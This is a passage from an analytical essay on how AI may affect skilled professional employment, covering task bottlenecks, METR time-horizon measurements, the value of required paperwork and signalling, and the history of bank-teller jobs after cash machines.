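The case for bottlenecks is stronger for the economy as a whole. Autor's (2026) lecture slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, summarise work by the economists Jones and Tonetti on what happens when machines become infinitely productive at some tasks but not others. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output. If tasks are hard to substitute for one another, infinitely productive software would raise total output by only about 2 per cent, because the other tasks would still limit it. If some tasks permanently need people, labour's share of all income eventually approaches 100 per cent, because machines make everything else so cheap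 that almost all spending goes on what people still do.

AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) makes a similar argument, on the condition that automation vastly outperforms the people it replaces. The lawyer's table shows why this condition matters. With three tasks automated, raising the software's quality from 1 to 2 raises output from 4 to 32. But better software can also replace her, because at quality 4 it can do her last task as well as she can and her work no longer adds anything.

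Autor describes that change by asking whether people would be missed if they decided not to go to work today. As long as some tasks need people, the value of an extra worker grows in step with total output, so a richer economy pays its workers more. Once machines can do every task, a worker is worth only the computing power they save, and that value stays the same however large the economy becomes. There would still be plenty of work, but people would no longer be needed to do it.

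Between these extremes, human tasks may keep dwindling without running out. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) derives a condition under which total labour income can hold up even as the human share of tasks approaches zero. Better tools and more capital must raise the productivity of the remaining work faster than that work shrinks, which is not guaranteed.

People may also lose tasks that they still do better than AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps, some of which AI can carry out in an unbroken chain. If AI does the steps before and after one that a person does better, letting AI do that step too can be cheapest. Consistent with this, the researchers found that in existing automation, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. A skilled person in the middle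 of a largely automated process is therefore less secure than someone with the same advantage whose tasks are next to each other.

Employers have a stronger reason to automate a worker's last task than any other. Imas imagines a $10 million investment that would automate one task. The firm would still have to pay the salary of a worker with 19 other tasks, but it would save the whole salary if that task were the only one left. He therefore worries more about lorry drivers than about consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores, because most of a long-haul driver's job is driving. A commenter on Imas's essay pointed out that as software takes over more of a varied office job, the job narrows and the firm gains more by automating the rest. The worker could become steadily more valuable and then suddenly lose the job.

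Even before that point, a worker may not receive the full value of the last task. Gans writes that once full automation becomes a credible threat, the effect on wages is harder to predict. A lawyer may contribute more than ever, but her employer has a better alternative when she asks for a rise.

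## The case that AI shrinks the need for skilled people

A lawyer with one task left still has a job. People who expect AI to shrink demand for skilled workers think she will lose that task too, and that neither cheaper services nor new kinds of work will make up for it. Their argument is strongest when laid out in steps:

1. Buyers need only so much. A company that signs 300 contracts a year needs at most 300 reviews. A manager with ten hours a week for reading can get through twenty half-hour reports, however cheap reports become.
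2. If buyers do want more, software can supply it. The manager could have AI summarise another two hundred reports, but if AI also writes them, the extra demand creates no work for people.
3. The bottleneck tasks fall one after another as AI improves.
4. New tasks go to AI as well. When web design appeared, no machine could do it, so people did. A general-purpose model may learn a new task as quickly as a person can.
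5. Firms stop fitting AI into existing jobs and rebuild the whole process without the role, much as mobile banking let customers bypass the teller.

The argument does not depend on the first step. Even if demand for legal help is as large as Chang believes, lawyers gain nothing from it if software handles the additional cases. The third and fourth steps matter most. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for 1987 to 2017, new tasks offset half of the loss from displacement. If machines had also taken the new tasks, the net loss would have been twice as large, before counting any gains from cheaper production. But those estimates end before generative AI, so the fourth step is still a prediction.

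Amodei is the best-known person to hold this view, despite his hopeful remark about the last 10 per cent. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He described a possible future in which output grows by 10 per cent a year while a fifth of people have no work.

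He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes AI as a substitute for human labour in general rather than for particular jobs. Someone who loses a junior job in law might therefore find AI doing similar jobs in finance and consulting. He also argued that AI companies identify each model's weaknesses and train the next one on those tasks. The hopeful remark came four months later. The warning and the remark can both be right if the last 10 per cent is a stage on the way to full automation. His forecast runs to 2030, so it is too early to judge, although some employers have already cut junior hiring.

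### Whole runs of steps at once

AI may take over several bottleneck tasks together. Demirer and colleagues, who model work as a sequence of steps (see the previous section), give the example of a data scientist who defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI does the three middle steps in a row, the data scientist checks only the report. The researchers assume that this check takes the same effort however many steps came before it, so a firm can give AI another step in the chain without adding a check.

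This can take work from a person who does it better, as an invented example shows. Suppose the data scientist can fetch the data in 20 minutes. Asking AI to do it and checking the result takes 25 minutes per attempt, and one attempt in ten fails and has to be repeated, so the average is about 28 minutes. If this step stands alone, the data scientist should keep it.

Now suppose AI already does the analysis and the draft. Each attempt takes 30 minutes of prompting and checking and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, so a successful report takes 37.5 minutes on average. If AI also fetches the data, the success rate drops to 72 per cent and the average rises to about 42 minutes. The firm spends about four more minutes on the report but saves 20 minutes on fetching the data.

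Longer chains of steps need much more reliable AI. If AI gets each of ten steps right 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 35 per cent of the time, and the half-hour check becomes 86 minutes of checking per usable report. At 99 per cent per step, it becomes 33 minutes. A firm could therefore find long chains useless for years and then adopt them quickly. Demirer and colleagues expect small improvements in AI to change little until they cross a threshold, when the cheapest way to organise the work shifts abruptly. A firm that once employed several specialists might then hire one person, possibly less skilled, to oversee the automation. This is the fifth step of the argument, and it is derived from costs.

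There is stronger evidence that AI does chains of consecutive steps than that this eliminates jobs. Demirer and colleagues combined lists of tasks with Anthropic's data on what people use its AI for. They found that AI does consecutive steps more often than chance would produce, and that it does fewer steps in occupations where the steps suited to AI are scattered. However, they used a GPT model to order the steps rather than observing the order in real workplaces, and their data measure AI use, not employment.

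A job is somewhat protected when the steps AI can do are scattered among steps it can't. A tutor keeps switching between preparing material and responding to a pupil, whereas a lecturer prepares in one block, which AI can take over. Even so, Demirer and colleagues expect AI to take over tutoring as a whole once it can do every part well enough.

### Jobs with few distinct tasks

A job made up of one or two tasks has even less protection. Imas's $10 million example showed why employers gain most from automating a worker's last task. He therefore predicts that a job with few distinct tasks is at risk even if nobody uses AI for it yet, because firms will work harder and invest more to automate it fully. His main examples are long-haul driving and warehouse work, such as picking and packing. Roughly three million Americans drive lorries, and companies already run driverless ones on limited routes.

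Consultants and doctors look safe by this reasoning, but employers also create narrow jobs within the professions by splitting tasks off from broad ones. Document review was a small part of the work in Remus and Levy's invoices, but firms had passed much of it to contract lawyers, for whom it could be the entire job. An exposure score for "lawyers" averages the two groups and so obscures the greater risk to contract lawyers. Beginners may be in a similar position if employers give them only the simplest work, which would fit Amodei's focus on entry-level jobs.

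### How fast AI is improving

Narayanan and Pace's model, in which AI becomes a closer substitute for people over time, shows why its quality matters more than its price. Buyers divide their spending between human work and AI work. If they would split it evenly at equal prices, AI's share is

1 / (1 + p^(σ−1))

where p is the price of AI relative to human work and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers switch when relative prices change. The table applies the formula to three values of σ.

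| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | AI's share at a tenth of the human price | At a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 91% | 99% |

When AI is a poor substitute for human work, cutting its price reduces AI's share of spending, because buyers spend the savings on the human work they still need. Narayanan and Pace assume that σ, which measures how easily AI can be substituted for human work, rises as AI companies use more computing power. They don't estimate how fast it rises in any profession.

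The most prominent measure of quality comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. METR then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and calls this the model's time horizon.

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's original paper extrapolated a slower trend and predicted a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the current pace, models would reach that horizon before the end of 2027.

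The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. However, a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A 27-hour horizon means that the model fails half the time on tasks as difficult as those that take people 27 hours. It does not mean that AI can take over any job made up of shorter tasks, and METR (2026) notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. The people who set the times had no background on each task, like a new hire, and someone who already knew the client or the code would have been faster. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found them 40 to 100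 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking than for software.

Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work a firm can automate. METR points out in its note that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

The third step's most serious limitation is that METR's tasks mostly have answers a computer can check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when success is vague or takes years to show. METR's update also tried tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that models were worse than people at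 scoring philosophical arguments. If that gap lasts, the tasks left to people will increasingly be those where AI improves most slowly.

AI also does worse on ordinary work than on tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style estimates of the length of task AI can complete with what OpenAI and Google reported about its performance on their own staff's work. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated length was 33 times what AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times what it could handle at Google. Naam produced the estimates by converting scores on a different index into METR's hours, which may account for some of the gap. But a gap that large is a good reason not to predict job losses from METR's chart.

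To judge the effect on jobs, it would be more useful to know how many human hours a given piece of work still takes, which METR has started to measure. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. After this single change of model, buyers would have to want about 1.8 times as much of this work to keep human hours level. The study was a pilot on one programming task, and every participant worked with the AI rather than being replaced by it.

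### Slow institutions

The main reply about pace comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast this happens. Regulation, professional norms, organisational inertia and political resistance slow adoption. Their view builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, which puts AI in the same class as electricity and the internet.

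Kapoor and colleagues say AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They also ask how to make trials faster, and they cite bans on AI legal advice as a case where protecting the status quo holds back progress. They would like to remove many of the obstacles that now protect professional jobs. Slow adoption therefore doesn't refute the argument that AI will replace skilled workers, though it does delay the predicted replacement.

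Postponement still matters a great deal to the people involved. An occupation that shrinks by half over five years loses about 13 per cent of its workers a year, which almost certainly means layoffs. If it takes thirty years, the loss is 2.3 per cent a year. If careers last forty years, about 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year, so retirements alone could account for that loss. In that case nobody loses a job, but employers hire almost no beginners.

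Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If AI stays poor at open-ended work, the third step of the argument fails, which would do more than delay the conclusion. They plan to repeat the test with better models, which is sensible because one round of rejections shows only what those models could do.

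### Licences, liability and trust

Some obstacles to replacing skilled people would remain even if AI could do their work. A law may require a licensed professional to approve it, a client may want someone to sue if it goes wrong, or people may trust a person more.

Licensing protects a professional role better than it protects the number of people in it. Suppose a lawyer must sign every contract review, and the time needed to do so responsibly falls from ten hours to half an hour. One lawyer can then do the work of twenty, and clients would have to want twenty times as many reviews to keep all twenty busy. Legislators can also change the rule, and clients who pay for the signature have a reason to ask them to.

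A careful professional has to spend some minimum amount of time checking the software's work, because she is liable for mistakes she misses. That minimum could fall as the software's record improves. An insurer or an AI company might also agree to cover the losses for a fee, and the client would then have someone to hold liable without hiring a lawyer to check the work.

Trust could last longer, depending on why people trust the professional. A client who trusts an accountant because she makes few errors may come to trust software that makes fewer. But a patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a human being wants something that better software can't provide. If enough buyers will pay for a human being, the argument fails for that kind of work. This seems more plausible for therapy or teaching than for reviewing a lease.

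Some economists reply that people will have work as long as computing power is scarce, even if AI is better at everything, because it makes sense to use AI where its advantage is greatest. That would rule out permanent mass unemployment, but it would help skilled workers less, because their pay could not exceed the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. The economist Pascual Restrepo derives this limit on pay in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025).

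## The argument that much required writing has little value

Some critics doubt that anybody wants many of the documents professionals write, an assumption that optimists and pessimists about professional jobs mostly share. They point out that professionals spend many hours on reports, forms, letters and applications that few people read. They argue that little of value would be lost if software took over this writing, and that the hours saved would be weak evidence about demand for real skill.

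Even if the critics are right, people can still lose their jobs. An analyst who writes a monthly report that nobody opens may earn the same salary as one whose report everybody reads, and demand for labour includes both. Useless work may be the easiest to lose, because an employer who needs twelve reports a year for the files won't order thirty when they get cheaper. In Goldberg's *Will A.I. Kill Meaningless Jobs?*, the economist Simon Johnson warned that eliminating such jobs would mean "the hollowing out of the middle class". Goldberg notes that many people have entered white-collar careers by working as paralegals, secretaries or assistants.

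If much required writing has little value, a fall in the hours spent on it does not necessarily mean that demand for skilled labour has fallen. A consultancy's staff may spend less time on status reports while its clients still want as much of their judgement as before.

### Graeber's thesis and AI

The best-known version of this argument is the anthropologist David Graeber's *On the phenomenon of bullshit jobs* (2013). It starts from John Maynard Keynes's prediction that technology would bring a 15-hour working week by the end of the twentieth century. Graeber thought the technology had arrived but pointless new jobs had absorbed the free time. Machines took over farm and factory work, while professional, managerial, clerical, sales and service jobs grew from a quarter to three-quarters of American employment between 1910 and 2000. He wrote that huge numbers of people spend their lives on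 tasks "they secretly believe do not really need to be performed".

A firm that wants profit shouldn't pay for useless work, so the thesis needs an explanation. Graeber (2018), in *Bullshit Jobs*, suggests several, including that managers' prestige depends on how many people work under them. He expected most of the useless jobs to be in "information work", which employs administrators, consultants, clerks, accountants and IT staff.

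The implications for AI are unclear. If managers keep staff for prestige, they have no reason to let anyone go just because software can do the work. An article in The Conversation draws this conclusion about ChatGPT and adds that automating unproductive work won't raise productivity. Graeber's history even suggests that organisations would respond to automation by inventing more administrative jobs. But an employer under pressure to cut costs might take the chance to stop paying for work that was never necessary.

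Professors soon applied the idea to their own paperwork. In The Atlantic's *The End of Recommendation Letters*, Ian Bogost describes a faculty lunch at which colleagues who had been worrying about students' use of ChatGPT realised that it could write their reference letters and grant proposals. One professor he spoke to roughly halved the time a letter took by using ChatGPT. Another used it to write the formal "assessment criteria" that went into a course proposal. Bogost concluded that much of what professors do all day is office work.

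Bergstrom and West, in *Bullshit Machines for Bullshit Work*, give another example of required writing with little value: progress reports that no one will read. They trace much pointless work to frictions, or obstacles that slow people down. Some frictions come from bad design, and others from administrators who want protection against complaints. Companies also create some on purpose. The *New York Times*, for example, used to let readers subscribe with a click but made them phone to cancel. A customer could have AI make that call, but Bergstrom and West expect an arms race between customers' and companies' software. They are unsure whether AI will reduce pointless work in the long run.

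### What workers say about their own jobs

Graeber held that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs are useful. In the preface to *Bullshit Jobs*, he cited a YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world and another 13 per cent were unsure. He argued that at least half of all work could disappear without making any real difference.

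Larger surveys that set a lower bar than contributing to "the world" find far fewer workers who consider their jobs useless. In *Socially Useless Jobs*, Dur and van Lent analysed how more than 27,000 workers in 37 countries responded to the statement "My job is useful to society". In 2015, about 75 per cent agreed, 8 per cent disagreed and 17 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Dur and van Lent count only the 8 per cent as seeing their jobs as useless and call the 17 per cent doubtful. Goldberg combined the two groups and reported that a quarter of workers see their jobs as potentially pointless. This triples the figure by including people who may have had no strong view.

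The share has not grown either. After fixing a coding error, Dur and van Lent (2019), in *Corrigendum*, put it at 12 per cent in 1989 and 10 per cent in 2005, compared with 8 per cent in 2015.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested Graeber's claims using a survey of 29,784 employees in 28 European countries. In 2015, 4.8 per cent said that they rarely or never had the feeling of doing useful work, down from about 7 per cent in 2005. The results also did not support Graeber's list of useless occupations. Only 1.3 per cent of legal, social and cultural professionals and 1.9 per cent of business and administration professionals felt useless, compared with 9.7 per cent of refuse workers, whom Graeber considered obviously useful. Soffia and colleagues suggest that bad management and a lack of respect make people feel useless, whatever their work is worth.

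American data fit Graeber's theory better. *New research validates “bullshit jobs” theory* (Dolan, 2023) reports on a study by Walo in which 19 per cent of workers saw their jobs as socially useless. According to the University of Zurich, people in finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to say so after Walo allowed for differences in working conditions.

These surveys are evidence against the claim that a third or more of jobs are useless. They are much weaker evidence about paperwork, because they ask about whole jobs. A doctor who rightly considers her job useful may still spend hours a week on forms that nobody needs. Workers may also not know whether their paperwork is needed. Graeber pointed out in The Economist's *Bullshit jobs and the yoke of managerial feudalism* that people are least likely to hear the truth when no one is really reading their reports.

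Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked about individual tasks instead. They had 202 American workers rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations on five statements, such as "The task feels pointless". Workers had a stronger desire for AI to do tasks that felt more pointless, with a one-standard-deviation increase in pointlessness associated with a 0.39-point increase in that desire on a five-point scale. They also thought AI would need less of their help with such tasks.

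However, the tasks scored as most pointless included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents. One nurse rated recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful than ordering and interpreting tests. Borrowers and patients would not call this work useless, so the scale probably measures tedium as well as uselessness. The scores are better evidence of which tasks workers would like to give up than of which tasks an organisation could do without.

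### Three reasons a document can be worth little

Cheaper writing has different effects depending on why a document is worth little:

- Nobody uses it. An office files a progress report because a rule demands one.
- It has only contest value. A longer bid helps a firm only if its rival's bid is shorter.
- It is a costly signal. A letter shows the writer's ability or commitment only because it takes effort to write.

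The simplest case is a report that is required but never used. A rule fixes how many reports the office needs, so demand does not respond to price. If AI cuts the work on each report from ten hours to one, total hours fall by 90 per cent, unless administrators ask for more because reports have become so easy to produce.

### Why cheaper pages may not save money in a contest

In a contest, both sides can write much more without either one gaining. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth V, and a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the pages submitted. If it writes x pages, its rival writes y and each page costs c, its expected gain is

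V × x/(x + y) − c × x

One more page adds about V × y/(x + y)² to the firm's expected winnings, so the firm keeps writing until this equals c, the cost of a page. The two firms are alike and write the same number of pages, so the condition becomes V/(4x) = c. Each firm therefore writes V/(4c) pages and spends V/4. The cost of a page affects how much they write but not how much they spend.

If two firms compete for a $400,000 prize and a page costs $100 to write, each writes 1,000 pages and spends $100,000. When AI cuts the cost to $25 a page, each writes 4,000 pages and still spends $100,000. Each still wins half the time, but the judge has 8,000 pages to read instead of 2,000. Both firms would be better off if they stopped at 1,000 pages, but neither does, because at that length an extra page is worth $100 to the firm and costs only $25.

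The price elasticity of demand here is exactly 1. If people do all the work on a page, their total hours stay the same. But some of the money may go to software. Suppose people earn $100 an hour and a page used to take one hour.

| Cost of a page | Pages per firm | Spending per firm | Paid to people | Hours of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, all for human work | 1,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
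| $25, all for human work | 4,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| $25, of which $5 is for human work | 4,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 | 200 |

If the software is almost free and a person checks each page for 15 minutes, the contest supports as much human work as before. If the person checks each page for only three minutes and the rest of the money goes to software, four-fifths of the work disappears. A contest can therefore keep an industry's spending the same while the industry loses jobs.

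The outcome also depends on who gets the software first. If only one firm can write at $25 a page, it submits 2,560 pages to its rival's 640 and wins 80 per cent of the time. Each firm then spends $64,000, so total spending falls by more than a third. But the expected gain of the firm without AI falls from $100,000 to $16,000, which gives it a strong reason to buy the software too. Once it does, each firm's spending returns to $100,000, so early savings are a poor guide to spending after everyone has the software.

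The model also has a limit, because at ten cents a page each firm would write a million pages, which no judge could read. Long before that, the judge would probably cap the length or stop rewarding it. With a cap of 1,000 pages and a cost of $25 a page, each firm would spend only $25,000, and the judge would lose nothing that mattered. The firms might then compete on something else, such as presentations. Lawsuits resemble this contest in some ways, but a judge's decision can also depend on what the pages say.

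### Letters as proof of effort

In *Setting time on fire and the temptation of The Button*, business school professor Ethan Mollick uses recommendation letters as his example of a costly signal. A good letter takes a long time to write, so a professor's willingness to write one is evidence that the student deserves support. Mollick gave GPT-4 a job description and a few facts about an invented student, and within seconds it produced a letter better than most of those he receives. He still writes his own letters but wonders whether this does his students a disservice.

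The best evidence on what happens next comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 61,000 coding jobs posted between 2021 and mid-2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. They used a language model to score how closely each letter fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a letter that scored one standard deviation higher helped a worker as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had good reason to value tailored letters, which reflected effort, because effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After ChatGPT spread, tailored letters no longer predicted success, and employers gave them much less weight.

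Employers received more applications as the letters became less informative. The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and the letters also got longer, so the total text an employer would have to read rose from about 2,600 words to 6,900. The average time workers spent on each application fell from 88 seconds to 65, but because there were more applications, their combined time per job rose from about 42 minutes to 68. These totals are rough because the timing data cover only some of the applications, and AI may not be the only reason for the increase in applicants. But they fit the contest model's prediction that making writing easier need not reduce total effort.

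Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a button that the same website introduced in April 2023 to write letters for workers on its more expensive plans. They compared workers with and without access, before and after the launch, and found that using the tool raised a letter's similarity to the job post by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most. Across the market, the correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. Employers relied more on workers' past record on the site, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

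Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the launch, though their data end five months later. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, yet the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent, partly because nobody had to spend time writing. If that is right, losing the letters would hurt the best workers but barely affect the market as a whole. Both studies use one website for small jobs, where letters run to about a hundred words and a bad hire costs far less than it would in a permanent job.

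When a signal becomes easier to fake, people can also end up producing more of it. Suppose that being seen as able is worth $1,000 to an applicant, and that a page of good writing costs a weak applicant $50 in effort and an able one $25. Twenty pages are enough to prove ability, because faking them would cost a weak applicant $1,000. The able applicant spends $500. If AI cuts the costs to $20 and $15 a page, it takes fifty pages to deter the weak applicant, and the able one spends $750. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses a fuller model with the same mechanism and shows that the extra signalling can outweigh what AI saves. Applicants in that model can also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Supervising these trials would create some work for people.

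### Dropped, automated or multiplied

When a document becomes too easy to write, an institution can drop the requirement, let AI read what AI writes, or accept more documents and pay people to sort through them. These choices have very different effects on employment. In an invented example, an office requires 100 reports a month, each taking three hours to write and half an hour to read. If AI drafts the reports and their number grows fivefold, a person still spends 15 minutes checking each draft.

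| Outcome | Reports | Hours of writing and checking | Hours of reading | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| The office drops the requirement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI writes and reads, and a person reads one in ten | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| AI drafts, and the number grows fivefold | 500 | 125 | 250 | 375 |

In the last case the office needs slightly more human work than before, but two-thirds of it is now reading.

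Mollick hopes organisations will get rid of meaningless tasks, and he thinks AI will expose those tasks and give organisations a strong reason to drop them. He also fears that people will instead use AI to write documents that other people use AI to answer.

*AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, describes how institutions have responded to AI after many had relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI, and reopened later. Newspapers, academic journals, legislators and courts face similar surges. Some institutions have temporarily stopped accepting submissions, while peer reviewers, courts and employers now use AI to sort what arrives. Schneier and Sanders see some benefit, because people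 who could never afford a professional writer can now put their case well. But none of their examples shows an institution hiring more readers, so the outcome that would create jobs has the least support.

Within companies, colleagues may do the extra reading. *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) popularised the word "workslop" for AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks substance. The article draws on a survey of 1,150 American desk workers by the Stanford Social Media Lab and the research arm of the company BetterUp. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to sort out. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53 per cent admitted sending it at least some of the time.

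BetterUp sells leadership coaching, as Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) mentions, so it benefits if employers think their staff use AI badly. Its estimate that workslop costs a company of 10,000 people $9 million a year relies on workers' own guesses about lost time and does not subtract the time AI saved the senders. The survey still suggests that work can move from the writer to the reader. It is also some evidence against the idea that nobody needs these documents, because people would be unlikely to spend two hours repairing a memo they could ignore.

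### What the paperwork may be for

Some documents look useless because people need them only when something goes wrong. Suppose someone consults one patient record in a thousand, and this prevents a $50,000 mistake. Each record is then worth $50 on average, although the nurse who writes them will see 999 go unread. Ghia and colleagues make a similar point about the tasks they studied, which may serve compliance or accountability even if they feel pointless. They suggest that AI could take over such tasks and preserve their function. That seems right for records, as long as they are accurate.

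Accountability is harder to automate. An official who has to write down why she refused someone a benefit needs to have a reason. If AI supplies the reason and she signs it, the file looks the same, but perhaps nobody has considered the case. An institution that wants a person to consider each case will still have to pay for that person's time, even if AI makes the text cheap to produce.

The same is true of a good recommendation letter, which requires the professor to think about the student. Bogost describes how Matt Huculak, a librarian, asked ChatGPT for an "excellent" reference letter and then tried to write the opposite of what it produced. Huculak thought the result was the most heartfelt letter he had written in a long time, and the student won a scholarship. This is only one anecdote, but in this case using AI led him to put more thought into the letter.

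Writing can also be how people work out what they think. A manager drafting a strategy memo may discover halfway through that the plan won't work, which is useful even if nobody reads the memo. Mollick warns that people who let AI write the first draft may not think problems through as deeply, though he offers this as a possibility, not a finding. An organisation could test whether anybody reads a report by not sending it for a few months and waiting for complaints. Testing whether writing the report improved the team's decisions would take much longer, because the organisation would have to compare the decisions themselves.

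## What happened to bank tellers, typists and accountants

Optimists about professional work often point to bank tellers, who remained in work for decades after cash machines arrived, and to accountants, whose numbers grew after the spreadsheet was introduced. Pessimists can point to typists, who have almost disappeared. These cases cover enough years to show what happened after each machine's first effects had worn off.

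### Bank tellers

The best-known account of what happened to bank tellers is Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015). Between 1988 and 2004, cash machines cut the number of tellers in an average urban American branch from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and other services. The case therefore seems to support both the argument that making work cheaper creates more of it and the argument that the remaining tasks become more valuable.

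But these figures imply that urban branches employed about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total. With 35 per cent fewer tellers per branch, banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to employ the same number, and they opened 43 per cent more.

Cash machines were also only one reason banks opened new branches. Many states relaxed their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s, according to the blog Conversable Economist, and Bessen's figures don't show how many branches banks would have opened without cash machines. Bessen writes that banks were competing for market share, so some of the new branches may have been opened mainly to win customers from other banks, like the contests in the previous section.

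The cash machine looks less helpful to tellers in longer records. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, Hunt and Hunt (1986) adjusted census counts from 1950 to 1980 to make them comparable. The table combines their figures with later ones from *Tellers*, a page in the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' careers handbook, an earlier edition of that page, and a Brookings op-ed, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* (2019).

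| Period | Number of tellers | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 to 1960 | 67,000 to 139,000 | +7.6% |
| 1960 to 1970 | 139,000 to 265,000 | +6.6% |
| 1970 to 1980 | 265,000 to 476,000 | +6.0% |
| 1980 to 2006 | 476,000 to 608,000 | +0.9% |
| 2006 to 2018 | 608,000 to 472,000 | −2.1% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 472,000 to 339,000 | −4.6% |

The United States had only 31 cash machines per million people in 1975, so most of the growth in teller jobs came before the machines were common. As the machines spread, job growth slowed to less than 1 per cent a year. The slowdown may have happened because banking was maturing, and the census counts aren't fully comparable with the later ones. Still, it is more accurate to say that teller jobs survived the spread of cash machines than that they grew because of it.

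The number of bank tellers was at or near its peak in 2006, at 608,000. By 2025 it had fallen by 44 per cent to 339,200, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects it to be 294,500 in 2035.

Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames mobile banking for the fall in teller jobs. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but customers still came to the branch, where tellers could do other things for them, until mobile banking removed the reason to come. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, reports that branches were the main way of banking for 36 per cent of customers in 2007 and 9 per cent in 2025. Oks concludes that firms displace few workers when they fit a machine into existing jobs, but many when they find a way of working that doesn't need those jobs. He thinks most firms are still fitting AI into existing jobs.

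The timing supports Oks. Teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007, so the financial crisis is a poor explanation for the decline that followed. But he overstates the iPhone's role. The handbook page with the 2006 count already reported that debit cards, direct deposit and online banking were reducing the need for tellers. Banks also seem to have kept their branches open at first and staffed them with fewer tellers. There were slightly more branches in 2017 than in 2007, according to the Brookings op-ed, yet by 2018 more than a fifth of teller jobs had gone.

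Oks also disputes a remark by the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, that there are more tellers today than when the cash machine was created. Vance is right on the counts above, since there were 265,000 tellers in 1970, though Oks's figures cover only full-time tellers. But the remark is misleading because it leaves out the growth before cash machines spread and the long decline since 2006.

Forecasts of teller employment were first too low and then too high. The Los Angeles Times' *FADING TRADITIONS* predicted 152,000 fewer tellers by 2005, but the occupation held up. The handbook page with the 2006 count then predicted growth to 689,000 by 2016. In 2019, the Brookings op-ed argued that tellers and machines would probably continue to work side by side because they had done so for so long, but teller employment then fell faster.

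Managers' choices also mattered. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of two American banks, found that the banks used different strategies when introducing new technology, and that these affected tellers differently.

### Typists and secretaries

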